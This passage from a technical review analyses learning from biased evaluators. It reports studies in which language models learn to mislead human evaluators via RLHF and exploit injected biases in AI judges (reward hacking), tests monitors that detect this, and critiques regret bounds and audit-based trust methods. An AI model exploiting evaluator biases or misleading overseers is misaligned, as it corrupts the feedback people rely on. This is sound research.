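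However, the story experiments had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) found that the code cut each story so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training with the general reward model, the language model ended up choosing the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

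They then repeated that experiment with a newer language model and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but without the story, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the learned reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. They found that about a third of the prompts in the programming data had also lost text. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators face it too, but their paper does not mention this.

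The human measurements still show that people approved wrong outputs more often after training. It is unclear whether ordinary training would produce the same effect, since a competent developer would normally let the reward model see the material it is judging. The two versions of the story experiment also fit the theory's account of incompetent evaluators. Training improved the arguments when the reward model couldn't check them, and improved accuracy when it could. But no training run contained both conditions, so the experiments don't show a model learning to persuade in one context and to be accurate in another.

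### AI judges with a known bias

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an AI judge scores each response against written criteria. Developers use the method for tasks such as medical advice, where no automatic checker exists. A judge in ordinary use has many biases at once, and nobody observes the true reward, so it is difficult to tell when a model has started to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by adding a bias of their own. Their training reward is

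judge's ordinary score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. A response with the feature therefore outranks one without it unless the second response has an ordinary score at least 0.5 higher. The ordinary score, which the researchers track separately, stands in for true quality, although it comes from an AI judge with biases of its own.

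Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on instruction following and on medical questions, with specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular output format as the feature in each run. The start of exploitation was defined as the first step at which two measures both passed set thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the ordinary score, and the share of high-scoring responses that contained the feature. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses.

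| Task | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Blessing phrases | – | Not observed |
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
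| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical questions | Output format | – | Not observed |

Within each task, the model exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that training first reinforces such a feature as a by-product of reinforcing good work. This evidence comes from only six runs of one model, but the order in which the model exploited the features was the same when they changed the size of the bonus. They suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the feature was so rare in the model's responses that the model would have needed longer training to find it.

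On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. In a separate run on instruction following, the model trained with the bonus scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without it. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an AI judge, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge also gave higher scores for the habits that the bonus rewarded.

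They also built a detection agent, a language model with analysis tools that searches the training logs for new behaviors. It can read the prompts, responses, criteria and overall score, but not the separate bonus. Its best version located the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of the six runs and was off by 82 steps in the sixth. Simpler monitors, which checked individual steps in isolation, failed to raise an alarm in three runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

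These experiments show that a policy will exploit a bias in its judge, but the researchers chose the bias and applied it to every prompt in a run. The differences between tasks show that a model may take up the same bias in one domain and not in another. They do not show that the judge's reliability differed between domains. A verifier described in Gupta and Joshi's review provides more direct evidence of uneven reliability, because it rejected far more correct answers on hard problems than on easy ones.

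### Whether most evaluators are wrong together

Wen and colleagues' results suggest how training could produce shared errors that a median or majority vote cannot correct. A single evaluator approved 46.7% of wrong story answers before training with the general reward model and 70.2% afterwards. If evaluators made independent mistakes and all wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority of five would approve about 44% of them before training, slightly fewer than one evaluator, and about 84% afterwards, considerably more. This calculation only illustrates the risk, because real evaluators are unlikely to err independently and the figures come from the experiment with the truncated stories.

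None of these studies shows a hostile majority in deployed models' training data. Shapira and colleagues report how many prompts give agreement the higher reward, not how many annotators prefer it. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% share of gameable users themselves. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-4o's change to user ratings but does not establish that most users preferred flattery on any particular topic. The panels in Ghasemi and Crowley's simulations, where 80% of evaluators are biased, are therefore stress tests, not estimates of what developers face. To estimate the real share of biased evaluators, a developer would need verified answers and many evaluators' judgements of the same responses for each kind of prompt.

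## Why feedback alone may not identify the true objective

A developer who has evaluators' scores but no verified answers may be unable to tell which evaluators are biased, however many scores they collect. Suppose most of a panel favours the answer that a tax cut raised employment. The tax cut may have raised employment, or most of the panel may be biased towards that answer. If two possible rewards would produce exactly the same feedback, the true reward is not identifiable, and no algorithm can determine from that feedback which one is true.

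Failing to identify the true reward is often harmless. Comparisons cannot determine its absolute level, for example, but the agent does not need that to find the best response. The ambiguity is a problem only when the rewards that fit the feedback have different optimal actions.

### Two worlds with the same feedback

Suppose that users ask whether the tax cut raised employment, and the agent can answer yes or no. The right answer has a true reward of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.5. In the yes-world the tax cut did raise employment, and in the no-world it did not. Suppose also that, for whatever reason, the evaluators' scores for each answer have the same distribution in both worlds. Then every algorithm does badly in at least one of them:

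1. The agent starts with the same information in both worlds, so it has the same probability of answering yes in the first round.
2. The scores it receives have the same distribution in both worlds, so its probability of answering yes is also the same in the next round, and in every round after that.
3. If it answers yes with probability q, it loses 0.3 × (1 − q) on average in the yes-world and 0.3 × q in the no-world. The two losses add up to 0.3 whatever q is.
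4. In at least one of the worlds, the agent therefore loses an average of 0.15 or more each time the question comes up.

If such questions make up a share μ of T rounds and the gap in true reward is Δ, true regret in the worse world is at least μΔT/2. With μ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.3, this lower bound is 1,500 over 100,000 rounds and 15,000 over a million.

The result concerns what an agent can guarantee without knowing which world it is in. An agent that always answers yes loses nothing in the yes-world, and a developer with good reason to think that world 90% likely could choose this policy and expect to lose only 0.03 per question. The argument also assumes there is no good compromise. If a response that sets out the evidence on both sides were worth 0.75 in either world, the agent could give it every time and lose 0.05 per question. Theorists have used related arguments to prove a no-free-lunch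 theorem for corrupted rewards and to show that an irrational person's choices need not reveal their preferences.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of worlds to show that extra evaluators cannot remove a bias they all share. In each of K episodes, M evaluators compare the result of the agent's actions with that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal evaluator would prefer the agent's result with a probability that depends on the true rewards. Each evaluator's probability may differ from the ideal one, but the differences can total at most ω over the whole run. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

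The √(K/M) part comes from noise and shrinks as sources are added. The ω part remains because the two worlds have different best actions, but every source flips a coin in both, so adding sources doesn't help the agent distinguish them. Suppose an ideal evaluator would prefer the better action to the reference 60% of the time and the worse action 40% of the time. A coin flip differs from either figure by 0.1, so a budget of ω = 1,000 allows 10,000 episodes of coin-flip feedback. The agent can only guess during those episodes. Choosing the worse action lowers the preference probability by 0.2, so averaged over the two worlds the agent loses 0.1 per episode, or 1,000 in all.

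Shi and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, which nearly matches the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a million episodes and ω = 1,000, the bound is 2,000 for one source and 1,100 for a hundred. More sources cut the part due to noise from 1,000 to 100 but leave the part due to bias unchanged. A persistent bias makes ω, like the corruption budget C, grow in proportion to the length of the run, so regret is linear.

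The lower bound allows all the feedback sources to be wrong at once, so it does not establish what an agent could do if some of them were honest.

### Ghasemi and Crowley's impossibility theorem

The current version of *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* claims that feedback is insufficient even when an honest minority exists. According to its Theorem 1, any algorithm that relies on evaluators' feedback alone has true regret proportional to T in the worst case. This would rule out every method of combining scores, whatever its breakdown point, and not only the mean and the median. Ghasemi and Crowley's argument runs as follows:

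1. In some contexts, which come up in a fixed share of rounds, biased evaluators outnumber honest ones.
2. In those contexts the honest evaluators report the true reward, and the biased ones report another function, g, which favours a different action.
3. There is a second possible world in which g is the true reward.
4. The feedback has the same distribution in both worlds.
5. Any algorithm therefore behaves in the same way in both worlds and has linear regret in at least one.

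The conclusion does not follow, because in this construction the two worlds produce different feedback. Suppose there are ten evaluators, two of them honest, and the yes-world is the one with the biased majority. There, the two honest evaluators score yes at 0.8 and no at 0.5, while the other eight report g, which scores yes at 0.5 and no at 0.8. In the no-world, the other eight still report g, but g is now the true reward, so the two honest evaluators report it too and all ten agree.

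An agent can therefore tell the worlds apart by checking for dissent, since noise averages out and a steady difference of 0.3 between evaluators soon becomes clear. A rule that follows any dissenters, and otherwise follows the consensus, chooses correctly in both worlds after a short period of learning. It would be a poor rule in general, since a lone dissenter is often wrong. But the theorem covers every algorithm, and this one has low regret in both worlds used in the proof.

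The feedback matches in both worlds if the two dissenters are the biased evaluators in the no-world. In each world, they then score yes at 0.8 and no at 0.5, and the other eight give the opposite scores. But the no-world now has an honest majority, so a developer who knew that biased evaluators outnumber honest ones on this topic could rule it out and follow the minority. The proof would then apply only to learners who do not know which side is larger, a weaker result than the stated theorem.

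### A repair with two equal blocs

Making the opposing groups the same size avoids this problem. Let a fraction α of the evaluators favour yes and an equal fraction favour no. Either bloc may be the honest one, and the remaining evaluators behave in the same way in both worlds. With ten evaluators and α = 0.2:

| Evaluators | Score for yes | Score for no | In the yes-world | In the no-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
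| Two in the yes bloc | 0.8 | 0.5 | Honest | Biased |
| Two in the no bloc | 0.5 | 0.8 | Biased | Honest |
| Six yes-men | 1.0 | 1.0 | Biased | Biased |

Both worlds have the same scores and the same share of honest evaluators, 20%, so knowing this share doesn't help the agent tell which bloc to believe. The two-world argument applies in full, and the agent loses at least half the gap, 0.15, per disputed question in the worse world.

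The blocs' records on other topics do not help either. Both blocs can be perfect on arithmetic in both worlds, so an agent that had checked a thousand of their arithmetic scores would still have no reason to prefer one bloc on tax. If each evaluator's reliability were the same on every topic instead of depending on context, a few sums with known answers could expose the biased bloc.

The repaired result does not require a majority of biased evaluators, since at α = ½ half the panel is honest and half is biased. The argument fails when the agent knows that more than half the evaluators are honest in every context, because two separate groups of honest evaluators cannot each contain more than half the panel. If two worlds have different true rewards in some context, their honest majorities in that context must share at least one evaluator. That evaluator reports the true reward in each world,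 so the feedback differs.

When half or fewer of the evaluators are honest, feedback can still narrow the possibilities. It leaves two candidates in this example, and some methods for data with an honest minority aim only to return a short list of candidate answers. Feedback can also show the agent which topic to have someone check, since the two blocs agree about arithmetic and disagree about tax. A bias shared by the whole panel would not produce any disagreement for the agent to notice.

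### What the learner must not know

The repaired argument depends on the agent's ignorance of how biased evaluators behave. If the developer knows that biased evaluators always reverse the true ranking but does not know who they are, both worlds remain possible. If the developer knows that the "no" bloc reverses rankings on economic questions, that rules out the "no" world and makes the bloc's scores useful evidence for "yes".

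A developer can sometimes identify a sycophantic evaluator without knowing the correct answer. Suppose users ask whether a tax cut raised employment. A sycophantic evaluator scores the same answer differently depending on whether the user supports or opposes the tax cut, while an honest evaluator gives it the same score. The sycophant's scores could be honest only if the true answer depended on who was asking, which the developer can rule out for a factual question. This test would miss an evaluator who favoured "yes" for every user because of a fixed political opinion.

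Assumptions about the true reward can also help identify it. For example, Ghasemi and Crowley simulate a panel of two honest evaluators, three inverters and five yes-men, and the proofs for their trust-learning method assume that the true reward is linear in the context's features. If the simulated reward is linear too, an honest evaluator's scores for an action follow one linear rule across all contexts, apart from noise. An inverter's scores follow that rule in half of the contexts and 1 minus that rule in the other half, and no single linear rule fits both.

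With enough data, an agent that knew the reward was linear could discard the three inverters without checking any answers, because their scores would not fit a linear rule. The five yes-men's constant score of 1.0 would fit one, but if they were right, all actions would be worth the same and the agent would lose nothing by following the honest pair. None of the baselines in the experiment uses this approach. The simulation therefore shows that the mean and the median fail on this panel, not that every method without verified answers must fail. Ghasemi and Crowley also present the median's especially poor result as a prediction of Theorem 1, but the theorem's limit applies equally to every algorithm, so it cannot predict which of two will do worse.

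The same restriction to linear rewards also limits the two-world argument. The argument needs two rewards that differ on disputed topics but match on the rest, and linear rewards that agree on a wide enough range of contexts agree everywhere. Linear rewards can still differ in this way if one of their features marks the topic. Large neural networks can represent such rewards too, so the assumption that makes the simulation succeed would help little with a language model, where the reward on arithmetic would barely constrain the reward on political questions.

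Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that audits, which check individual answers against verified truth, are necessary. The repaired argument supports the weaker conclusion that the agent needs some information beyond the feedback. Audits are one source, and a justified assumption about the evaluators or the true reward is another. The developer still needs a basis for that assumption, and a wrong assumption could make the agent confident in the wrong world.

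### A lower bound on the number of labels

If the feedback differs slightly between two worlds, the agent can eventually tell them apart, but it needs enough feedback to do so. Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate how much it needs when the evaluators are biased in a fraction α of contexts. The true rewards in the two worlds disagree only in those contexts. Each feedback label marks one of two actions as better. In the biased contexts, the label favours one action with probability ½ + ε, where ε is the tilt, and which action it favours depends on the world. Choosing the policy that suits the wrong world lowers average true reward by γ.

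The proof measures how much a label reveals about the world by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of how much more probable the label is in the real world than in the other one. For labels tilted by ε in opposite directions, this is

κ = 2ε × ln((1 + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)).

The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Labels from the other contexts reveal nothing, because the two worlds agree there. An agent that sees n contexts therefore gathers at most nακ of information on average.
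2. A standard inequality says that any method of choosing between two equally likely worlds is wrong with probability at least ¼ × e^(−information).
3. Each wrong choice costs γ, so the expected loss that remains is at least (γ/4) × e^(−nακ).

Suppose 5% of contexts are biased, labels in those contexts split 60 to 40, and the developer wants to reduce the expected loss to γ/100. Then α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and κ is about 0.081. The bound equals γ/100 when e^(−nακ) = 0.04, so the agent must see at least 794 contexts, of which about 40 will be biased.

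Gaikwad describes this as an exponential barrier. But the exponential describes how quickly the bound on the loss falls as contexts accumulate, and in the example every further 171 contexts cut it in half. The minimum number of contexts is

n = ln(γ / 4η) / (ακ),

where η is the target loss. This grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Rare contexts and small tilts do make n large, since κ is roughly 8ε² when the tilt is small, but in proportion to 1/(αε²) and not exponentially.

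Less is also at stake when the biased contexts are rare. If the wrong action loses 0.3 in each of them and they make up 5% of the total, γ is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 per round. The target of γ/100 is then a loss of 0.00015 per round, which is stricter than most developers would need.

### Whether the labels in the bound are misleading

The formula also behaves oddly for a theory of bias, because a larger tilt makes the agent's task easier. With 5% of contexts biased and the same target:

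| Tilt ε | Split of labels in biased contexts | Minimum number of contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 50 | No number is enough |
| 0.05 | 55 to 45 | 3,209 |
| 0.1 | 60 to 40 | 794 |
| 0.3 | 80 to 20 | 78 |

In this table, the most strongly biased evaluators are the most informative, and the hardest case is the coin flip that Shi and colleagues use. If the tilt pulled labels away from the truth, the most biased evaluators should do the most harm. The formula instead treats the tilt as a signal of which world is real. Whether the labels carry that signal depends on how the tilt is defined.

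Under Gaikwad's definition, the better action changes from A to B between the worlds, and the labels' tilt relative to the better action also reverses, so the two changes cancel. The table compares this definition with one in which the labels tilt towards A in the A-world and towards B in the B-world, with ε = 0.1 in both cases.

| Definition | World | Labels that favour the better action | Labels that favour A |
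|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt relative to the better action | A is better | 60% | 60% |
| Tilt relative to the better action | B is better | 40% | 60% |
| Tilt towards a fixed action | A is better | 60% | 60% |
| Tilt towards a fixed action | B is better | 60% | 40% |

When the tilt is relative to the better action, 60% of labels favour A in both worlds. The labels therefore can't be used to tell the worlds apart, so κ should be 0, not 0.081. By the same two-world argument as before, the expected loss in the worse world stays at γ/2 or more however many labels are collected. The bound of 794 contexts is true but badly understates the problem.

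When the tilt is towards a fixed action, the calculation of κ is correct and the agent can learn. But 60% of labels then favour the better action in both worlds, so the evaluators are merely unreliable, and an agent that follows the majority of labels will eventually be right. The theorem then describes how slowly an agent learns from noisy feedback. Neither definition produces the paper's intended result, a bias that misleads the agent at first but that a very large amount of feedback can overcome.

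### What the calibration oracle adds

Gaikwad compares this bound with the performance of an agent that has a calibration oracle, a source that tells it which contexts are biased. The agent waits for the oracle to flag a context, asks for a label only there, and after enough labels chooses the action that most of them favour. The number of labels it collects is

ln(γ/η) / (2ε²).

For a tilt of 0.1 and a target of γ/100, this comes to about 230 labels. Only one context in 20 is biased, so the agent has to draw about 4,605 contexts to get that many labels from biased ones.

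An agent needs at least 794 contexts according to the lower bound, and the method with the oracle uses more than that. An agent without the oracle might need 794 contexts, 4,605, or some other number, so the two results don't show whether the oracle helps.

Sequential testing, which Gaikwad mentions, comes closer to the lower bound by letting the agent stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If labels in the biased contexts favour the better action 60% of the time, the agent can stop when one action is 12 labels ahead. It will then be wrong less than 1% of the time and will need about 59 labels on average, which take about 1,180 contexts to collect. This is within a factor of two of the lower bound.

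The lower bound cannot distinguish agents that have the oracle from agents that do not. It compares two worlds in which the same contexts are biased, and it holds for every algorithm, including one designed for this pair of worlds. Such an algorithm already has the list of biased contexts built in and lacks only the identity of the world. The limit of 794 contexts therefore applies with or without the oracle. To show that the oracle helps, a proof would have to compare worlds in which different contexts are biased.

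Suppose there are 20 topics, each with 5% of the questions and two possible answers. On 19 topics, 60% of labels favour the better answer. On the remaining topic, 60% favour the worse one. The labels split 60 to 40 on every topic, so an agent that sees only the labels cannot tell which topic is reversed. Its best policy is to follow the labels everywhere, and if a wrong answer carries a loss of 0.3, it loses an average of 0.015 per round for as long as it runs. If an oracle names the reversed topic, the agent can choose the other answer there and avoid the loss.

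In this example, the oracle does more than exponentially reduce the feedback needed, because no amount of feedback could replace it. But the agent must also know what a flag means. If a flag meant only that the evaluators were unreliable on the topic, the agent could not tell whether to follow their labels or reverse them. Gaikwad's method follows the majority label in flagged contexts, so on a reversed topic it would collect 230 labels from evaluators who are misleading it and accept the majority as correct.

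A real detector would also make mistakes. Suppose it flags half of the biased contexts and 5% of the others. An agent that needs 230 labels from biased contexts must then draw about 9,210 contexts. The detector flags about 668 of these, including about 438 unbiased contexts whose labels provide no evidence about the disputed question and could distort the vote.

Gaikwad suggests three ways to build a detector, but the paper tests none of them. A developer could train a preference model and look for contexts where its predictions conflict with a separate audit set. This works only if the audit set contains verified answers, because labels from the same evaluators would share the bias.

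Another option is to train two models on different parts of the information and flag contexts in which they disagree. In the example with two equal blocs, models trained on different blocs would disagree about tax, which is useful even though it would not show which bloc was right. If the evaluators shared a bias, models trained on them would agree, and the bias would not be flagged.

The remaining proposal is to intervene by asking for labels under changed conditions. For example, repeating a question with the user's stated opinion reversed can expose sycophancy without verified answers. For this test, the developer must know that the reversal should not change the right answer.

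## Learning when to trust each evaluator from audits

Audits can supply information that feedback may lack, but verified answers are usually too scarce to train an agent on directly. Ghasemi and Crowley use these answers to grade the evaluators instead. Each audit checks one action but tests every evaluator who scored it. An evaluator who passes can then supply feedback on thousands of actions that nobody checks. This works only if an evaluator's accuracy on audited actions predicts its accuracy on unaudited ones, which may not be true when bias depends on context.

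### Epistemic Source Alignment

The first version of the idea, from February 2026, is Epistemic Source Alignment. Ghasemi and Crowley give every evaluator a weight, and all the weights start equal. In each round the method computes the weighted average of the evaluators' scores and passes it as the reward to an ordinary learning algorithm. In a random fraction of rounds it also looks up a verified value z for the action and updates the weight of each evaluator m:

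w_m ← w_m × exp(−η × |score_m − z|).

It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The absolute difference is the evaluator's loss, and η determines how much one error counts.

Suppose every biased evaluator's average loss exceeds every honest one's by at least a margin γ. After n audits, the ratio of biased weight to honest weight is at most its starting value times e^(−ηγn). If 80% of evaluators are biased, the ratio starts at 4. With η = 0.5 and γ = 1, it is at most 4 × e^(−6), or about 0.01, after 12 audits, which take about 240 rounds at a 5% audit rate. The paper's exponent uses t, its symbol for rounds, but the weights change only when there is an audit.

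A margin of 1 is large. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a biased evaluator adds 0.4 to a quarter of the audited actions, the margin is 0.1 even if the honest evaluators make no errors. The same reduction then takes 120 audits, or 2,400 rounds.

The margin condition can also fail when honest evaluators are noisy, because the loss counts noise as well as bias. Suppose an honest evaluator's scores are off by 0.3 on average through noise alone. Another evaluator has no noise but adds 0.4 to flattering responses, which make up half of those audited. Their average losses are 0.3 and 0.2, so the method gives more weight to the biased evaluator. After 100 audits, the honest one has less than 1% of the biased one's weight. Averaging each evaluator's signed errors separately for each kind of response would avoid this, since the noise would average out and leave the bias.

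The update rule doesn't support Ghasemi and Crowley's claims that, when all ten evaluators were biased, the method drove every weight to zero and fell back on choosing at random. The weights always sum to 1, so they can't all reach zero. If all ten evaluators make the same error, each keeps a weight of 0.1 and the learner receives the biased score unchanged.

The other claim concerns biased evaluators who can change their bias to win back influence. In one simulation, their bias fell almost to zero. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that an evaluator loses its influence if its bias is larger than 2σ, where σ is the typical error of the audits themselves. With σ = 0.2, however, this still allows a bias of 0.4, which is enough to reverse a true gap of 0.3. Evaluators who reform also don't regain influence under this rule, because once their losses match those of the honest evaluators, the ratio between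 the two groups' weights stops changing.

### Checks on lava and lies about candy

Epistemic Source Alignment gives each evaluator one weight for all contexts, so it can remove only the biases that the audits expose. In its main demonstration, the maze in which 80% of evaluators praise a worthless candy cell, the result depends heavily on what the audits cover.

In the maze, the biased evaluators' harmful lie is about candy, but the audit is a safety check on lava. When the agent steps into lava and is audited, z is −50. The biased evaluators report −1, so their loss is 49, and with η = 0.5 a single audit multiplies their weight by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The method catches them because Ghasemi and Crowley made the same evaluators lie about both candy and lava. The table compares them with evaluators who lie about only one.

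| Evaluator | Score for lava | Score for candy | Factor applied to the weight by one lava audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −50 | −0.1 | 1 |
| False about both | −1 | +10 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| False about candy only | −50 | +10 | 1 |
| False about lava only | −1 | −0.1 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

An evaluator that gives honest scores for lava and false scores for candy keeps full trust no matter how many audits test lava. If eight of the ten evaluators were like this, the weighted score for candy would stay at 7.98, the same as the plain mean, and the agent would seek the candy. The method would also discard an evaluator that was wrong only about lava, and so lose its correct scores for candy.

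Auditing the candy cell would solve the problem quickly. The true value there is −0.1, so the biased evaluators' loss would be 10.1. One audit would cut the weighted score from 7.98 to about 0.15, and a second would bring it below zero. But a developer who knew to check the candy would already know where the bias was. Ghasemi and Crowley say the method's main limitation is its reliance on fixed, hand-designed checks.

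In this maze, the agent also has to enter lava before a lava audit can happen. At the paper's audit rate of 10%, it enters lava ten times on average before the first lava audit and loses 50 each time, which is acceptable in a simulation.

In the Hopper experiment, the audits may have been much more informative. The appendix describes a check on whether the robot moves forward when it applies effort, but the table of settings lists the audit signal as the true reward. If the table is right, the agent saw the true reward about 5,000 times, since the audit rate was 10% over 50,000 steps. The paper does not compare its method with an agent that learned directly from those 5,000 rewards, so the result does not show how much the evaluators' feedback contributed.

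### How CESA-LinUCB works

Ghasemi and Crowley's later method makes trust depend on the context. They call it CESA-LinUCB, for Contextual Epistemic Source Alignment with a linear upper confidence bound. It assumes that true reward is linear in the context's features, with separate unknown weights for each action. Ghasemi and Crowley give the algorithm as a loop:

1. The agent observes the context x. For each evaluator m it computes a trust score between 0 and 1 by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_m·x)), where θ_m is a list of weights on the features.
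2. For each action, it predicts the reward by regression on past feedback and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It takes the action with the highest total.
3. It collects every evaluator's score for that action.
4. With probability p_aud, it also orders an audit, which returns z = 1 if the action was good and z = 0 if not. It marks an evaluator 1 if the evaluator's score roughly agrees with z and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts θ_m slightly so that the trust score moves towards the mark.
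5. It adds all the scores to the regression for the chosen action and weights each by the trust score from step 1.

Suppose an evaluator starts with a trust score of 0.9 in every context (θ_m·x = 2.2) and then fails an audit on a political question. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update subtracts 0.45 from the weight on each of the two active features, a constant present in every context and a feature that marks political questions. Trust falls to 0.79 on politics and 0.85 on arithmetic. If the evaluator keeps passing on arithmetic and failing on politics, the two scores move apart, because each failure lowers the weight on the political feature, which doesn't affect trust on arithmetic.

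The trust scores then change what the agent learns. Suppose all ten evaluators score an accurate response at 0.8, two honest ones score a flattering response at its true value of 0.5, and the other eight score it at 0.9. With equal trust, the flattering response averages 0.82 and ranks first. With trust of 0.9 in each honest evaluator and 0.1 in each of the others, it averages 0.62 and the accurate response ranks first. The eight biased evaluators still have almost a third of the total trust, and since the formula never sets trust to zero, some of their bias always remains.

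Only relative trust matters in the long run. If the agent gave all ten evaluators a trust score of just 0.01 on some topic, the regression would learn more slowly but would still settle at 0.82. The method therefore cannot abstain on a topic where the whole panel is unreliable.

### False trust and false distrust

A trust model's two kinds of mistake affect regret very differently. False trust gives biased scores high weight in the regression. Their error doesn't average out, so Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that regret is linear. False distrust discards honest scores. The remaining scores are still correct on average, so the agent still reaches the right answer but has less data to learn from. If it keeps a share ρ of the honest feedback, regret is of order d√(T/ρ), where d is the number of features. Keeping a quarter of the feedback doubles the regret, and keeping 1% multiplies it by ten.

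This asymmetry is a good reason to require strong evidence before trusting an evaluator, but it has limits. False trust causes linear regret only if it changes which action looks best. In the example above, biased evaluators would need more than 75% of the total trust before their extra 0.4 outweighed the true gap of 0.3. False distrust does little harm only while enough honest evaluators remain in each context. If the agent wrongly distrusts the only two honest evaluators on a topic, it relies on the biased ones instead.

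### The regret bound and its assumptions

The main theorem states that, with high probability and up to logarithms, the true regret of CESA-LinUCB is at most of order

√(T × d_VC / p_aud) + d√T + ε_tol × T.

The middle term is the usual regret for learning linear rewards, and the last is the regret from the small biases that the tolerance ε_tol allows. The first term is the regret from learning which evaluators to trust. It depends on the VC dimension d_VC, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classification rules is, defined as the largest number of points that the rules can separate into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three suitable points in a plane but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. With d features, linear boundaries have a VC dimension of d + 1.

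The first term comes from adding up the trust models' errors. After t rounds the agent has about p_aud × t audits, and a classifier trained on that many examples has an error rate of order √(d_VC / (p_aud × t)). With 20 features and a 5% audit rate, this rate is about 20% after 10,000 rounds and 2% after a million. Summing this rate over T rounds gives the first term, up to a factor of 2.

Besides linear rewards, the theorem needs three assumptions:

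- **Realizability.** The true boundary of each evaluator's trust region has a form that the trust model can represent. A linear trust model can represent an evaluator who is reliable on one side of a line. It can't represent one who is reliable on moderately difficult questions but biased on both the easiest and the hardest, if difficulty is a single feature.
- **Audit fidelity.** In every context, the mark that an evaluator receives in an audit matches its true status with a probability above one half by some fixed margin.
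- **Bias span.** Bias that the agent wrongly trusts has some effect on the regression. This assumption doesn't make learning easier. It only excludes bias that would do no harm.

The error rate also assumes a classifier that best fits all the audits so far, as standard results of this kind do. CESA-LinUCB instead takes a single small step after each audit, so its classifier may lag behind the best fit.

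### Biased scores that stay in the regression

The first term of the bound adds roughly one unit of regret for each round in which a trust model errs. This accounts for the loss in that round, but the wrongly trusted scores stay in the regression at their original weights and can mislead the agent long after the trust model has improved.

For example, suppose the agent chooses between an accurate response worth 0.8 and a flattering one worth 0.5. In the first 100 rounds, it tries each response 50 times and trusts evaluators who give everything 0. The trust model then becomes perfect. If the agent adds an uncertainty bonus of 1/√n to its estimate for a response with n scores, both responses total 0 + 0.14. Suppose it happens to try the flattering response next. An honest score of 0.5 raises that response's total slightly, so the agent keeps choosing it and the total climbs towards 0.5. The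 accurate response stays at 0.14, so the agent never tries it again and never gets the honest scores that would correct its estimate.

In half of such cases, the agent settles permanently on the flattering response. Averaged over both cases, it loses about 15,000 in true reward over 100,000 rounds, although the trust model erred in only 100 rounds. The bonus in the formal theory grows with the logarithm of T, but here it would have to more than triple before the agent returned to the accurate response.

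He et al. show where the standard argument fails. They split the error of an ordinary regression into one part due to noise and one due to corruption. The general bound on the second part is of order C, the total corruption, which leads to a regret term of order C√T. If trust errors add up to a C of order √T, as in the bound for CESA-LinUCB, that term is linear in T and the regret bound guarantees nothing.

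He and colleagues' own method, which gives less weight to feedback the agent is uncertain about, would repair the argument but weaken the bound. It reduces the corruption term to dC, so the first term of the bound would become d√(T × d_VC / p_aud), which is larger by a factor of d. The agent would also need an upper limit on the total of the trust errors in advance, and if the true total exceeded it, the method's guarantee would allow linear regret.

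With that extra factor, the theory no longer shows that the evaluators are useful. If each audit revealed the action's true reward plus noise, an agent that learned from audits alone would have regret of order d√(T / p_aud), because it would learn in only a fraction p_aud of rounds. The table compares the three bounds for 20 features and a 5% audit rate, omitting constants, logarithms and the tolerance term.

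| Bound | T = 100,000 | T = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| CESA-LinUCB as claimed | 12,800 | 128,000 |
| With uncertainty weighting | 136,000 | 1,360,000 |
| Audits alone | 28,300 | 283,000 |

At 100,000 rounds, the repaired bound exceeds the most any agent could lose. It becomes informative over longer runs, since the loss per round goes to zero, but it stays well above the bound for an agent that ignores the evaluators. These are upper limits on regret, so CESA-LinUCB may still do better than audits alone in practice.

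Another possible repair is to store all past feedback and recompute its weights whenever the trust model changes. In the example, the agent would then discard the 100 false scores as soon as it stopped trusting the evaluators who gave them. This would need more memory and computation, and a different proof, because the weight on an old score would depend on everything that happened afterwards.

The tolerance term raises a similar issue. For small errors of size ε that persist in every round, He et al. give a near-optimal regret of √d × ε × T, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is about 4.5 times the ε_tol × T in Ghasemi and Crowley's bound, so a tolerance of 0.05 could mean a loss of about 0.22 per round instead of 0.05.

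### Evaluators who approve of everything

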